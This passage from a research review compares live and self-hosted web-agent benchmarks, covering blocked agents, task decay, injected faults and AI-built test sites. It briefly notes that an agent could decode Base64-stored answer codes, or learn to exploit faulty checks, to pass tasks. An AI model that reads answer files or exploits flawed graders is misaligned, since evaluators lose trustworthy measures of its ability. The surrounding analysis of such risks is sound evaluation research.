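XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes the maintainers' repairs to the benchmark, gives more examples. An internet speed test removed its option to export results, which changed what the task required. Apple changed the addresses of its product comparison pages, and a car rental company started using CAPTCHAs.

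Websites also treat agents differently from people. In ClawBench, agents left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, while people left about 200, and the agents didn't move the mouse at all. Sites can easily detect these differences. One agent had to apply for an apartment on Zillow, but the site showed it a button that visitors must hold down to prove they are human. The agent tried several ways to simulate the press, then gave up and moved to another rental site, where it got no further than the search box.

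Such blocks contributed to eight of the 26 Sonnet 4.6 failures that Zhang and colleagues examined. If the same share applied to all 102 of its failures, blocks would have affected about 31 tasks, or a fifth of the benchmark. Whether blocks should count against the agent depends on the purpose of the test. A blocked agent is no help to someone looking for an apartment on Zillow. But a researcher comparing two models would learn more from a score that leaves out blocked runs, especially if the models ran from different networks.

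Location has similar effects. ESPN shows different sports on its home page in different countries, Amazon changes its language, and sites in the European Union must ask visitors about cookies. Some sites, such as the NBA's, block visitors from certain places. Akkil and colleagues recommend running every test from an address in the United States, which makes results easier to compare but doesn't show how an agent would perform elsewhere.

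### Keeping a live test current

Dates are the easiest part to maintain. The script in Emergence WebVoyager keeps a hotel stay the same number of days ahead, though a room in Bali may still be harder to find in one month than another. According to Jang and colleagues, Navi-Bench, a benchmark by the company Yutori, creates both the instruction and the conditions for success from the current state of the website as well as the current date.

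When a task stops working, its authors can replace it. Xue and colleagues promise to use new tasks of similar difficulty, but small differences in difficulty add up. If they replaced 30 of the 300 tasks, and an agent's success rate was 20 points higher on the new tasks than on the ones they replaced, its overall score would rise by two points even though the agent had not improved.

Akkil and colleagues suggest removing broken tasks and recalculating all earlier scores without them. Old and new scores then cover the same tasks, but this works only if developers have published a result for each task. It doesn't help with tasks that have become harder or easier without breaking. The most direct solution is to run the old and new agents again in the same week, but this is expensive, and the old agent may no longer be available.

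Repairing OSWorld took about ten people roughly two months. They worked on some 300 reported problems, many of them in tasks that don't use the web. Where possible, they changed the check rather than the task, to keep scores more comparable. For example, some checks now accept an approximate web address instead of requiring a particular page structure. They had to change other tasks. The ticket seller SeatGeek blocked agents too often, so they replaced it with a similar site. They also used proxies, which send traffic through another address, to reach sites that tried to keep automated visitors out. Using proxies makes the test more reliable but overrides the wishes of the sites' owners.

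Before these repairs, some testers had fixed problems privately, and some had changed tasks to get higher scores. XLANG Lab now offers to run agents itself for a verified leaderboard and asks developers to compare new scores only with results on the repaired version. For tasks that kept breaking because of outside websites, the maintainers began building simulated pages they control.

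## Whether results on copies hold on the real web

A simulated website makes a test easier to repeat, but the results are useful only if they help predict how agents do on real websites. Results from a copy can be wrong about an agent's success rate, which of several agents is best, or why agents fail. They can also be accurate on one of these and wrong on another. For example, if every agent scores ten points too high on a copy, the ranking is still correct. A copy can also give the right success rate but misrepresent why agents fail. This could happen if its calendar is harder to use than the real one but it never shows a CAPTCHA, and the two differences cancel out.

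To test whether an agent's success rate on a copy holds on the real site, researchers would need to run the agent on the same tasks on both sites, in the same week, and grade both sets of runs the same way. To test whether the ranking of agents holds, they would need several agents, because two would rank in the same order on both sites half the time by chance, and four would do so one time in 24. To test whether the causes of failure are the same, they would have to label the failures on both sites or change one condition at a time and measure the effect.

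The causes of failures are especially hard to establish on live sites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how ready online shops are for agents, points out that these failures can combine the agent's own limits with restrictions or missing information on the site.

### Scores on both kinds of benchmark

Several systems have scores on both self-hosted and live benchmarks. The table includes a result from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and a small experiment in which Miyai and colleagues wrote 70 chores for real websites to compare with WebChoreArena.

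| System | Self-hosted | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Surfer 2 | 69.6% (WebArena) | 97.1% (WebVoyager) |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% (WebArena Verified) | 92.8% (Online-Mind2Web) |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% (WebChoreArena) | 31.4% (70 chores) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% (WebChoreArena) | 24.3% (70 chores) |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% (WebChoreArena) | 5.7% (70 chores) |

Surfer 2 and GPT-5.4 scored about 26 points higher on live sites than on copies, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 12 points lower. Almost everything else about the tests also differed for Surfer 2 and GPT-5.4, so their higher scores don't show that the real web is easier than WebArena. Surfer 2's live test was WebVoyager, whose tasks are fairly easy. Andreux and colleagues used 590 of its 643 tasks, sent the Google tasks to Bing, and used proxies to get around blocks. They graded the runs by a majority vote of three GPT-4o judges, which they didn't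 do for WebArena, and gave Surfer 2 a different model for checking its own answers. OpenAI let GPT-5.4 use both the page's code and screenshots on WebArena Verified, but only screenshots on Online-Mind2Web.

The choice of tasks alone can produce a larger gap than any in the table. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 153 real websites for *WebHarbor*, with AI systems writing the code and people checking the results. In tests that used no live sites, a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 62.8% on the copies of WebVoyager's sites but 19.7% on WebHarbor's own test set, which has many tasks that require logging in or changing something.

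The comparison by Miyai and colleagues is more informative because one team wrote both sets of chores. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets. But GPT-5 completed 22 of the 70 live chores and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the result supports only the conclusion that both models are much better than GPT-4o. The two stronger models scored lower on the live sites, but this is also hard to interpret because many of the sites blocked agents.

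*WebForge* (2026), a benchmark on generated websites, offers weaker evidence. Its ranking resembles that of a live benchmark by the company Browser Use, but only two of the models the paper names, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, appear in both lists. The paper did not formally study the correlation, which was outside its scope.

### The closest thing to a matched test

No study appears to have run matched tasks on a live site and its copy with the same agents and grading. *WebHarbor* comes closest, comparing four agents on the live WebVoyager benchmark and on copies of the same 15 websites.

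| Agent | Live WebVoyager | Copies of the same sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

All four agents scored higher on the copies than on the live sites and ranked in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. GPT-5.1 was 10.5 points behind Qwen3-VL-235B on the live sites and only 1.7 points behind on the copies, a gap so small that another run might reverse their order.

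The difference between scores on the copies and live scores also varies by model, so no fixed correction converts one into the other. Subtracting the average difference, about 11 points, from the scores on the copies would predict a live score of 64% for GPT-5.1, eight points too high, and 68% for Orchard-4B, six points too low.

Wang and colleagues say scores are higher on the copies because the copies have no outdated tasks or blocked access. They found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date. But if Orchard-4B had failed all of those, it would have had to pass 95% of the rest to reach its live score of 74.1%, and it passed only 78.5% of tasks on the copies. The live test therefore probably used an updated task list, left out invalid runs, or had a more lenient judge. The live score for Qwen3-VL-4B comes from an earlier paper, so not all the live runs were done under the same conditions.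 The comparison is good evidence that copies can preserve a ranking, but weak evidence of how much they raise scores.

#### A ranking that changed

In other *WebHarbor* results, the ranking of four versions of one small model did change. The second version was trained on recorded examples. The third, OpenWebRL-4B, started from the second and then practiced on 704 live websites. The fourth, WebHarbor-4B, also started from the second but practiced on the rebuilt sites.

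| Version | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena, 226 tasks | *WebHarbor*, 306 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| Trained on examples | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| Practiced on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% | 19.7% |
| Practiced on copies | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Practice on live sites raised the model's score by 20 points on Online-Mind2Web but lowered it on both self-hosted benchmarks. The 5.7-point drop on WebArena could be chance, but the 9.4-point drop on the rebuilt sites is larger than its margin of error of about seven points. A developer with only the self-hosted scores would have concluded that the practice made the model worse.

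The copies could still be realistic despite this drop. Live benchmarks mostly involve finding information without logging in, while the self-hosted ones also require agents to change accounts, orders and settings. Practice on live sites may have made agents better at finding information but worse at making changes, and a live benchmark full of account tasks might show the same drop.

#### How robotics handles the same problem

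Roboticists face a similar question when they test a robot's software in simulation. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes the mean maximum rank violation, a measure of how badly a simulation misorders the systems it tests. For each system, researchers find the others that the simulation puts in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. They then average these values across all systems, counting zero for a system with no such errors.

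The rank violation for the four versions above is (0 + 20 + 20 + 0)/4 = 10 points, with Online-Mind2Web as the real setting and WebArena as the simulation. The ordinary rank correlation is 0.8, which is high even though WebArena reverses two versions that are 20 points apart. The rank violation is zero for the four agents in the earlier comparison.

In robotics, simulations don't always rank models in the same order as real-world tests. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models for controlling robots and found rank correlations between simulation and reality of only 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure of success. The mismatch was worst for tasks that needed precise alignment. Websites should be easier to copy than physical contact between objects, but the robotics results are a reason to test whether rankings of web agents carry over to the real web rather than assume they do.

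*Physical AI* also describes a way to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Applied to web agents, it would be

estimated live rate = rate on the copy + average of (live result − copy result)

where the average covers only tasks that the agent attempted in both places. Suppose an agent completes 70% of 800 tasks on copies, and testers run a random 100 of them on the live sites too. If 20 of these succeed only on the copy and six only on the live site, the correction is −14 points and the estimated live rate is 56%. The correction has a margin of error of almost ten points, so the testers would need about 400 pairs to halve it. Even so, they would run only half of the tasks on live sites.

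A controlled site can also stand in for the live one. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) trains agents on clones of WebArena's sites and treats the originals as if they were real services. Researchers could run matched tasks on the originals and the clones without the sites changing or blocking the agents. Comparing the results would show how well a cloning method reproduces a site's functions, but not how agents cope with being blocked.

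### Adding one condition to a controlled site

Researchers can add one feature of the real web to a site they control, instead of comparing a copy with a live site. WebPageBench does this on a small scale with interchangeable date pickers, and *StressWeb* (2026) adds several kinds of disturbance. Three other projects have tested faults, redesigns and software updates.

#### Network and server faults

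*WAREX* places a proxy between the agent and the website, so neither one's code has to change. The proxy can delay a page or replace it with an error message. In one condition, pages load ten seconds late and the agent gets a network error. In another, the agent gets a server error (code 500). A person would normally refresh the page in either case.

The tests used GPT-4o in three agents, one for each benchmark, with limits of 20 to 30 steps. The experimenters also repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

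| Benchmark | Tasks | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 660 | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 112 | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager (live) | 643 | 42.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, a network error cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because the agent usually declared the task impossible. An extra instruction to recover from errors almost solved the problem on WebVoyager, helped somewhat on WebArena and didn't help on REAL. All three agents used GPT-4o, so the ability to recover depends heavily on the rest of the agent setup and on the site. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may recover without being told to.

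These drops don't show how much faults cost agents on the real web, because *WAREX* causes the faults deliberately. If a network error affects a share q of tasks, the expected WebArena score is

(1 − q) × 12.4% + q × 3.7%

If one task in 50 had an error, the score would fall only to 12.2%. Predicting the real loss would require measuring how often agents encounter such errors.

The effect of a fault can also differ between a copy and a live site. In a third condition, the proxy delayed some of the scripts that make buttons and images work. This hardly affected results on WebVoyager but did affect those on WebArena and REAL, so a tester who had seen only the self-hosted results would have overestimated the problem. Live pages load many scripts, so delaying five of them may not matter, while a simpler page may depend on each one. The browser-control software also differed, and one program tolerated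 much longer delays than the other.

#### Old and new designs of the same site

*TimeWarp*, from March 2026, has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs based on different periods of the web. The oldest have plain pages and sometimes a search box at the bottom, while one of the modern designs has icons and pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and goals are the same in every design. Of the 231 goals, 103 are for testing, and the scores are averages over three runs.

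People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every design. The agents used small open models, and their results depended on how they received the page. Qwen3-VL 8B scored between 20.4% and 27.8% when given the page's code, and between 2.6% and 21.4% when given screenshots with numbered elements. The code probably varies less than the appearance, so a redesign has less effect on an agent that reads the code.

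Training on one design made agents more fragile. The first row below shows the text model Qwen3 4B without training, and the other rows show it after training on the oldest design or on the first five designs.

| Training | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
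| Designs 1–5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest design barely improved the score on that design and roughly halved the score on design 5. Training on five designs improved the score on all five and on the sixth, which the model hadn't seen. If the same holds for stronger models, an agent trained on a single copy of a shop could lose much of its advantage when the real shop changes its layout, and a test on that copy alone would not reveal this.

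The designs are reconstructions based on archived pages, and all six versions of a site share most of their underlying software. Real redesigns often change what a site can do as well as how it looks, which can make a task easier, harder or impossible.

#### Updates and pop-ups

Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) and similar methods let agents reuse saved procedures, or "skills". Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, tested whether these skills survive changes to a site. They wrote 355 tasks for GitLab, Magento and WordPress, a program for publishing websites. The agents learned skills on one version of each site and then attempted the tasks under six conditions:

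- the original version
- the original version with changes to its layout and page code
- the original version with pop-ups that block clicks until the agent deals with them
- a different version or visual theme of the same software, by itself and with each of the two additions above

A person checked that every task had a working solution in all six conditions. The results are averages over three models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table leaves out the changes to layout and page code, which had the smallest effect. These changes lowered the average from 46.4% to 41.1% on the original version and from 35.5% to 29.4% on the other version.

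| Skill method | Original | Original, pop-ups | Other version | Other version, pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI | 53.7% | 24.4% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| AWM | 50.1% | 22.5% | 41.3% | 16.9% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 19.1% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Average | 46.4% | 22.0% | 35.5% | 15.4% |

The ranking changed along with the scores. ASI was about seven points ahead of WALT on the original sites, so anyone who tested only on those would have chosen ASI, but it was three points behind on the other version with pop-ups. The second gap is small enough to be partly chance, but ASI had clearly lost its lead.

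Skills account for less of the loss than the benchmark's name suggests. With pop-ups on the original sites, ASI used a skill about 0.29 times per task, and 55% of those uses failed, which is roughly 16 failed uses per 100 tasks. The score fell by 29 points, so many of the additional failures must have come from the agent's ordinary clicking and typing. Chen and colleagues recovered some of the loss by making the agent compare possible actions with what the current page allowed. With GPT-5 mini and the same saved skills, this raised ASI's success rate with pop-ups on the original sites from 26.7% to 33.2%.

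In this case, testing the two changes separately would have predicted their combined effect fairly well. On average, the other version alone preserved 77% of the original successes, and pop-ups alone preserved 47%. If the two effects multiplied, the average with both would be 16.8%. The measured figure was 15.4%.

### How much controlled variation can replace

This evidence may mean that testers can recover most of what live testing offers by adding enough variation to copies. On a copy, they can show every agent the same pop-up at the same moment, which is impossible on a live site, and so identify what caused a failure. Combined effects may be predictable, as they nearly were for updates and pop-ups. Of the four versions of the small model, the one that practiced only on rebuilt sites also had the best live scores. None of WebVoyager's sites were in its training set, so it must have learned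 something from the copies that holds on the real web.

The opposing view is that a copy leaves out whatever nobody thought to simulate. The conditions in three of the experiments had already been seen on real websites. *WAREX* takes its faults from earlier studies of web failures, *TimeWarp* takes its designs from archived pages, and *SkillShift-Bench* takes its updates from published versions and themes. None of the three includes a site that recognizes an agent by its typing speed and locks it out, although ClawBench suggests that such blocks are a common cause of failure. Wang and colleagues also replaced some interactive maps and live price displays with static versions, and say that rebuilt sites can't fully reproduce personalized pages or outside services. Zhang and colleagues add that live sites are better for testing agents against manipulative page designs, which occur there naturally.

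For a condition that testers already know about, a controlled experiment is better than a live test because it isolates that condition. But it can't show how common the condition is on the real web, or how many other conditions the copy is missing. Copies are therefore most reliable for comparing agents that differ widely in ability, and least reliable for predicting the success rate a user will get.

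Researchers could test which reading is closer to the truth by using copies to predict how agents will score on live sites. They would copy a set of sites, measure how often faults, pop-ups and blocks occur on the originals, and add them to the copies at the same rates. They would publish expected scores for several agents, then run the same tasks on the live sites and have people label the cause of each failure. If the live scores fell within the predictions' margin of error and nearly all the failures came from problems already included in the copies, testers could do most of their work on copies. If the agents ranked differently on the live sites, or if reviewers kept finding other causes of failure, even a very elaborate copy would be a poor substitute for live runs.

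## Websites built by AI for testing

Building test sites by hand is slow. According to *WebForge*, the 175 office tasks in TheAgentCompany took about 3,000 person-hours, or 17 hours each, even though the team used existing open-source software. Hand-built benchmarks therefore tend to have only a few sites. Live websites are plentiful, but testers can't control them. Coding models can now write a small website, with its data, tasks and success checks, in an hour or two for a few dollars.

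*WebForge*, from April 2026, describes a "trilemma" between realism, reproducibility and scale: live sites are realistic and self-hosted sites are reproducible, but tests of both kinds take too much manual work to produce in large numbers. "Trilemma" slightly overstates the conflict, since testers can make a self-hosted site more realistic by adding pop-ups, as *SkillShift-Bench* did. The main obstacle is the manual work, which AI can do.

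### From a plan to a working site

WebForge uses four AI agents in sequence. The first receives one of seven subject areas and a difficulty level from 1 to 3. It plans the user's request, the site and the solution, and rates the task on seven aspects of difficulty, such as the number of pages to visit and the amount of calculation. In the published example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a draft at a setting that favors unusual ideas, and Claude Opus 4.5 revised it.

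The example is a request to book a wedding venue in May 2026 for 80 guests with premium catering. The date should be in one of the two cheaper price tiers, fall while the white roses are in full bloom, and be a Saturday if possible. One chart on the site shows the cheaper dates, May 15 to 31. Another shows the roses at their peak from May 13 to 19. The only Saturday that fits both is May 16. The venue costs $3,200, catering costs $90 per guest, and there is a 10% service fee:

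(3,200 + 80 × 90) × 1.10 = $11,440

Claude's revision added the Saturday and the fee. Gemini's draft had accepted any of four dates.

The second agent builds the site. It looked at three real wedding websites for design ideas, collected or generated ten images, and wrote eight pages. The site has no server program or database. It keeps the booking in the browser's local storage, as REAL's replicas do, so a tester can reset it by clearing that storage. Sites built this way are easy to share, but they can't include features that need a real server, such as letting two people edit the same document.

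The third agent wrote ten more pages so that links such as "Blog" and "Contact" led somewhere, and replaced browser alert boxes that many agents can't close. It also made the site more annoying by adding a cookie banner and a pop-up advertisement, which appears after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds. Two agents being tested can therefore see the pop-up at different points in the task, which makes the test slightly less reproducible. Using the same delay in every run would fix this.

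WebForge has three ways of checking a result:

- **Direct answer.** The agent reports a value that it found, such as a price.
- **Operation code.** The site works out a code from what the agent has done, and the agent reports the code.
- **Mixed.** The agent reports both, as in the wedding task.

In each case, a language model compares the report with the reference answer. The correct wedding booking produces the code GEG-2026-05841. A booking on a suitable weekday produces a code ending in 05842, and one with the wrong catering produces a different code. The agent can't tell from the code's format that it has made a mistake, but its developers can use the code to identify the mistake.

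This is a neat way to check actions on a site without a database. However, the codes are stored in a file in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. WebForge calls this encryption, but an agent that can read the site's files could decode the answer in one step. Testers need to block or monitor access to those files.

The fourth agent receives the solution and carries it out in a real browser. The wedding task took it 24 steps, many of them spent on the date field. The field had changed the typed date to one in the year 516 and the venue's price to $0. The agent noticed that the total was wrong partly because its instructions included the correct one. It eventually got the form to accept the date, and the task passed. This shows that the booking is possible, but an agent under test has no correct total to compare with and may fail because of the form rather than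 the charts.

Of the 1,260 tasks that WebForge generated, 934 passed this test. In its trials, 107 of those were solved by none of the 14 model configurations. Most of the 107 were at the hardest level, but 15 were at the easiest, where a typical task was solved by ten of the 14. Those 15 are a good place to start looking for remaining faults.

### Recreating a site from screenshots

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, from March 2026, starts from real websites instead of invented ones. A coding agent running on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a site such as CarMax and writes the pages, a server program and a database. It also writes a programming interface, a set of Python commands that can query the site's data directly. The agent then opens the site in a browser, compares it with the screenshots, writes bug reports and fixes the bugs. Building a site and its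 tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average.

The programming interface provides the reference answers. One task is to find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. A model writes the instruction and a short program that requests the Columbus listings in order of price and returns the name and price of the first one, which become the reference answer. Nobody has to copy an answer from a page, and a tester can rerun the program at any time. The tested agent has no access to the interface and must use the website.

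The project generated 7,400 tasks in this way. Four graduate students reviewed a sample and judged that 90% of the tasks were possible and 76% of the checks were correct. The sample seems to have had 30 items, so the 76% figure could be off by about 15 percentage points. The most common fault was that a reset, which should restore the original data, filled the database with new random data and made the recorded answer wrong. Rerunning the program catches this.

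Some of the checks also share the weakness of WebArena's phrase search. In one task, the agent must report how many cats a pet adoption site lists, and the check accepts any answer that contains "2".

The coding agent tried to build 136 websites. Of these, 39 were unusable, most often because the agent had not written a script to start the server or had not produced any tasks. The other 97 became training sites.

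### Looking right and working right

Screenshots show how a page looks but not what happens when someone uses it. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore had an agent explore each real website, record the pages before and after its actions, and then build a local version with matching behavior. Their collection, from October 2026, has 244 sites in 14 subject areas, including shopping, travel, government and healthcare.

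The 244 sites were counted because their home pages responded, which does not show that the rest of each site works. Two of the home pages, for Cohere and United Airlines, were blank. Construction records exist for 85 sites, of which 59 passed the project's own final checks. Model calls for 84 of those 85 sites cost at least $2.63 per site on average.

Xie and colleagues compared their copies of five websites (Apple, arXiv, Cambridge Dictionary, ESPN and Hugging Face) with those from WebHarbor, where people had worked with coding agents on each site. Three people who didn't know which copy was which compared 14 pages with images of the originals. A separate set of 30 tests covered functions such as searching, submitting forms and saving changes.

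| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity to the original (1 = identical) | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Overlap with the original's text (1 = identical) | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Pages judged closer to the original (of 14, two ties) | 12 | 0 |
| Function tests passed (of 30) | 19 | 23 |

WebAnything's copies looked more like the originals than WebHarbor's did but passed four fewer tests. That difference could be due to chance, so the table doesn't establish that WebHarbor works better. It is better evidence that a closer visual match doesn't guarantee better function. The text scores may also exaggerate the visual gap, because the experimenters extracted the original text with JavaScript turned off and the copies' text with it turned on.

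WebAnything's copies passed 19 of the 20 tests that the experimenters could run. The other ten tests could not run, which in most cases indicates that a function was missing rather than broken. Testers can avoid writing tasks that need a missing function. A function that gives wrong results does more harm, because an agent has no reason to distrust it.

For most tests, how a site works matters more than how it looks. A test of whether an agent buys the right shampoo still works if the shop's colors are slightly wrong, but not if its basket is broken. Appearance matters more for agents that work from screenshots, and a close copy also preserves the crowded layouts that make real pages difficult.

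A drawback of close copies is that a model may remember facts about the original. To prevent this in WebPageBench, Emelyanov and colleagues removed brand names and gave the bookshop's catalog 75 invented author names and 229 invented titles.

### When the site, the task and the check share an error

The most serious objection to generated sites is that one model may write the site, the task and the check. It can then make consistent mistakes across all three, and a test that only compares them for inconsistencies will not detect those mistakes.

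Suppose a model builds a shop website with a price filter that should show products at $50 or less but leaves out those at exactly $50. The model then writes the task "How many lamps cost $50 or less?" and uses the same filter to get the reference answer, 11. An agent that reads the whole list finds a twelfth lamp at exactly $50 and fails, while one that uses the filter answers 11 and passes. Rerunning the model's solution doesn't reveal the error, because it uses the faulty filter again.

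How easily this happens depends on where the reference answer comes from. WebForge sets the answer in the plan, before the site is built. If the plan listed 12 lamps but the site's filter showed 11, the agent testing the solution would find the mismatch. The recreated websites get their answers from the finished site, so a fault in the site's search function can pass into the answer. In WebForge, though, a misconception in the plan can shape both the site and its reference answer.

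#### Separate checkers

Using different models for different jobs should make shared errors less likely. On a sample of 210 tasks, WebForge found that 74.1% passed the browser test with the full process, but only 59.5% did without the second model's revision of the plan. Removing the agent that repairs the site as well lowered the share to 51.4%. The revision clearly prevents many faults, but these figures cover only faults that the browser test can detect.

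WebAnything has a separate verifier, which tests a frozen version of the site and can't edit the code. If the recorded evidence shows a fault, the verifier sends the site back for repair. If the evidence is unclear, the system returns to the real website to collect more. The verifier failed 139 of the 219 cases that had passed the builder's own tests. There was concrete evidence of a fault in 39 of these failures, across 22 sites.

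On a site called Stashmedia, the builder had reported no broken images on 25 pages, but the verifier found some on three archive pages. On another site, a cookie banner blocked 11 links that the builder had counted as working.

The 39 cases show that a builder's own tests are not enough, but they don't give a reliable error rate. The builder and verifier demonstrably tested the same thing on the same version of the site in only one case, Stashmedia. In the others, the site or the scope of the tests may have changed between the builder's tests and the verifier's. Xie and colleagues also confirmed that repairs had fixed 18 recorded problems, though they had examined only 49 of 1,007 records closely enough to tell.

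The verifier was not fully independent of the builder, because both mostly ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Starting fresh without the builder's notes helps the verifier catch careless mistakes, but it helps less with a misunderstanding that the model has every time. Comparing the copy with the real website is probably a stronger safeguard, because the original doesn't contain the model's errors. This comparison isn't possible for an invented site, like the wedding venue.

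#### How much checking helps

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of checking the same 500 generated sites. Without checking, the sites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links and contradictory data, and only about half of the tasks were possible. The table gives the share of tasks for which a program found a working solution, the share that people completed, and the average time spent checking and repairing a site.

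| Checking method | Solution found | Completed by people | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One GPT-4 verifier | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Majority vote of five verifier outputs | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
| AutoGen, a general system of several agents | 88.7% | 89.2% | 28 |
| Fixed rules and specialized verifiers | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

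Each specialized verifier looks for one class of defect, such as contradictions between pages or missing steps in a task. Together they did better than five votes on the same broad question and took about half the time. This fits the idea that a model tends to miss the same defects when it answers the same question repeatedly, and that asking different questions helps find them.

In the second row, fixed rules raised the share of tasks with a known solution but lowered the share that people completed from 36.9% to 27.2%. A developer who looked only at the automatic measure would have thought the sites had improved. The two measures also differ for the AutoGen tasks, where people completed a slightly larger share than the program could solve, perhaps because they tried only a sample or found solutions that the program missed.

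People who work from the instruction alone are therefore the best available test for shared errors. They only need to review a random sample. If 100 randomly chosen tasks had no faulty checks, the share of faulty checks across all tasks would very likely be below 3%. People can also write the tasks and checks themselves and leave only the variations to software. WebPageBench did this with its 65 original tasks. Its software changes a control, such as the calendar, but copies the instruction and success conditions unchanged, so it can't introduce a new error into either.

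### Training on generated sites

Most of these projects are meant to train agents as well as test them, and training needs far more sites and tasks. For *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) generated 2,810 sites with Anthropic's Claude Code and combined them with recordings of real websites. The table shows how small models performed before and after training, all on benchmarks that other teams built.

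| Training data | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreated websites | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Recreated websites | Llama 3.2 3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Recreated websites | Llama 3.2 3B | Online-Mind2Web (220 live tasks) | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| WebAnything | Qwen3.5-9B | REAL (91 tasks) | 24.2% | 34.1% |
| WebAnything | Qwen3.5-9B | WebArena Verified | 16.4% | 29.7% |
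| Weblica sites and recordings | Qwen3-VL 8B | Online-Mind2Web (live) | 28.6% | 39.2% |

Each of these scores rose, on live websites as well as self-hosted ones. Some of the individual gains are uncertain. On REAL, the trained model solved 15 tasks that the original had failed and failed six that the original had solved, a difference that chance alone would produce about 8% of the time. Together, though, the results are good evidence that agents learn something on generated sites that is useful elsewhere. The models are small and started with low scores, so the gains may not carry over to the strongest agents. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes much larger models that were also trained partly on reconstructed websites, but the training included so much other data that the contribution of these sites is unclear.

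The gain on WebArena Verified was uneven. Success on tasks that change something rose from 10.5% to 42.0%, while success on tasks that ask for information fell from 20.8% to 12.0%. Much of that fall may come from formatting, because the trained model passed 105 of the 325 information tasks instead of 39 when Xie and colleagues ignored errors in the answer's JSON format. They didn't rescore the original model this way, so it's unclear whether training made it worse at finding information. They also didn't check for overlap between their training tasks and WebArena Verified, as they did for two other benchmarks. Their collection includes a copy of GitLab, which WebArena Verified also uses, so some of the gain could come from practice on the same software.

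#### Why training sites make a weaker test

An agent may do well on a site it has trained on because it knows the layout or has learned to exploit a faulty check, so a high score there is weak evidence of its ability on other sites.

New sites from the same generator are a better test, but they still resemble the training sites. Kar and colleagues found that Claude Code produced sites with a narrow range of styles and content unless they assigned each site a random category and visual style. The model's score rose from 56.9% to 70.6% on 250 generated sites kept out of training, and from 28.6% to 39.2% on live Online-Mind2Web tasks.

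Most of the gap between 70.6% and 39.2% existed before training. The untrained model already scored 28 points higher on the generated sites, probably because their tasks are easier. Training also raised the score more there, by 13.7 points compared with 10.6, so a developer who tested only on generated sites would have overestimated both the agent's ability and its improvement.

Training can also tolerate faults that would spoil a test. Kar and colleagues trained on tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, and NorthCUA's developers select tasks in a similar way. This removes impossible tasks, which would count against every agent in a benchmark, because every attempt at them fails. It doesn't remove solvable tasks whose checks are wrong, and keeping only tasks that an existing agent can solve would make a benchmark too easy. A collection that works well for training therefore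 still needs human review before anyone uses it to compare agents, and those agents should have trained on sites from a different generator.
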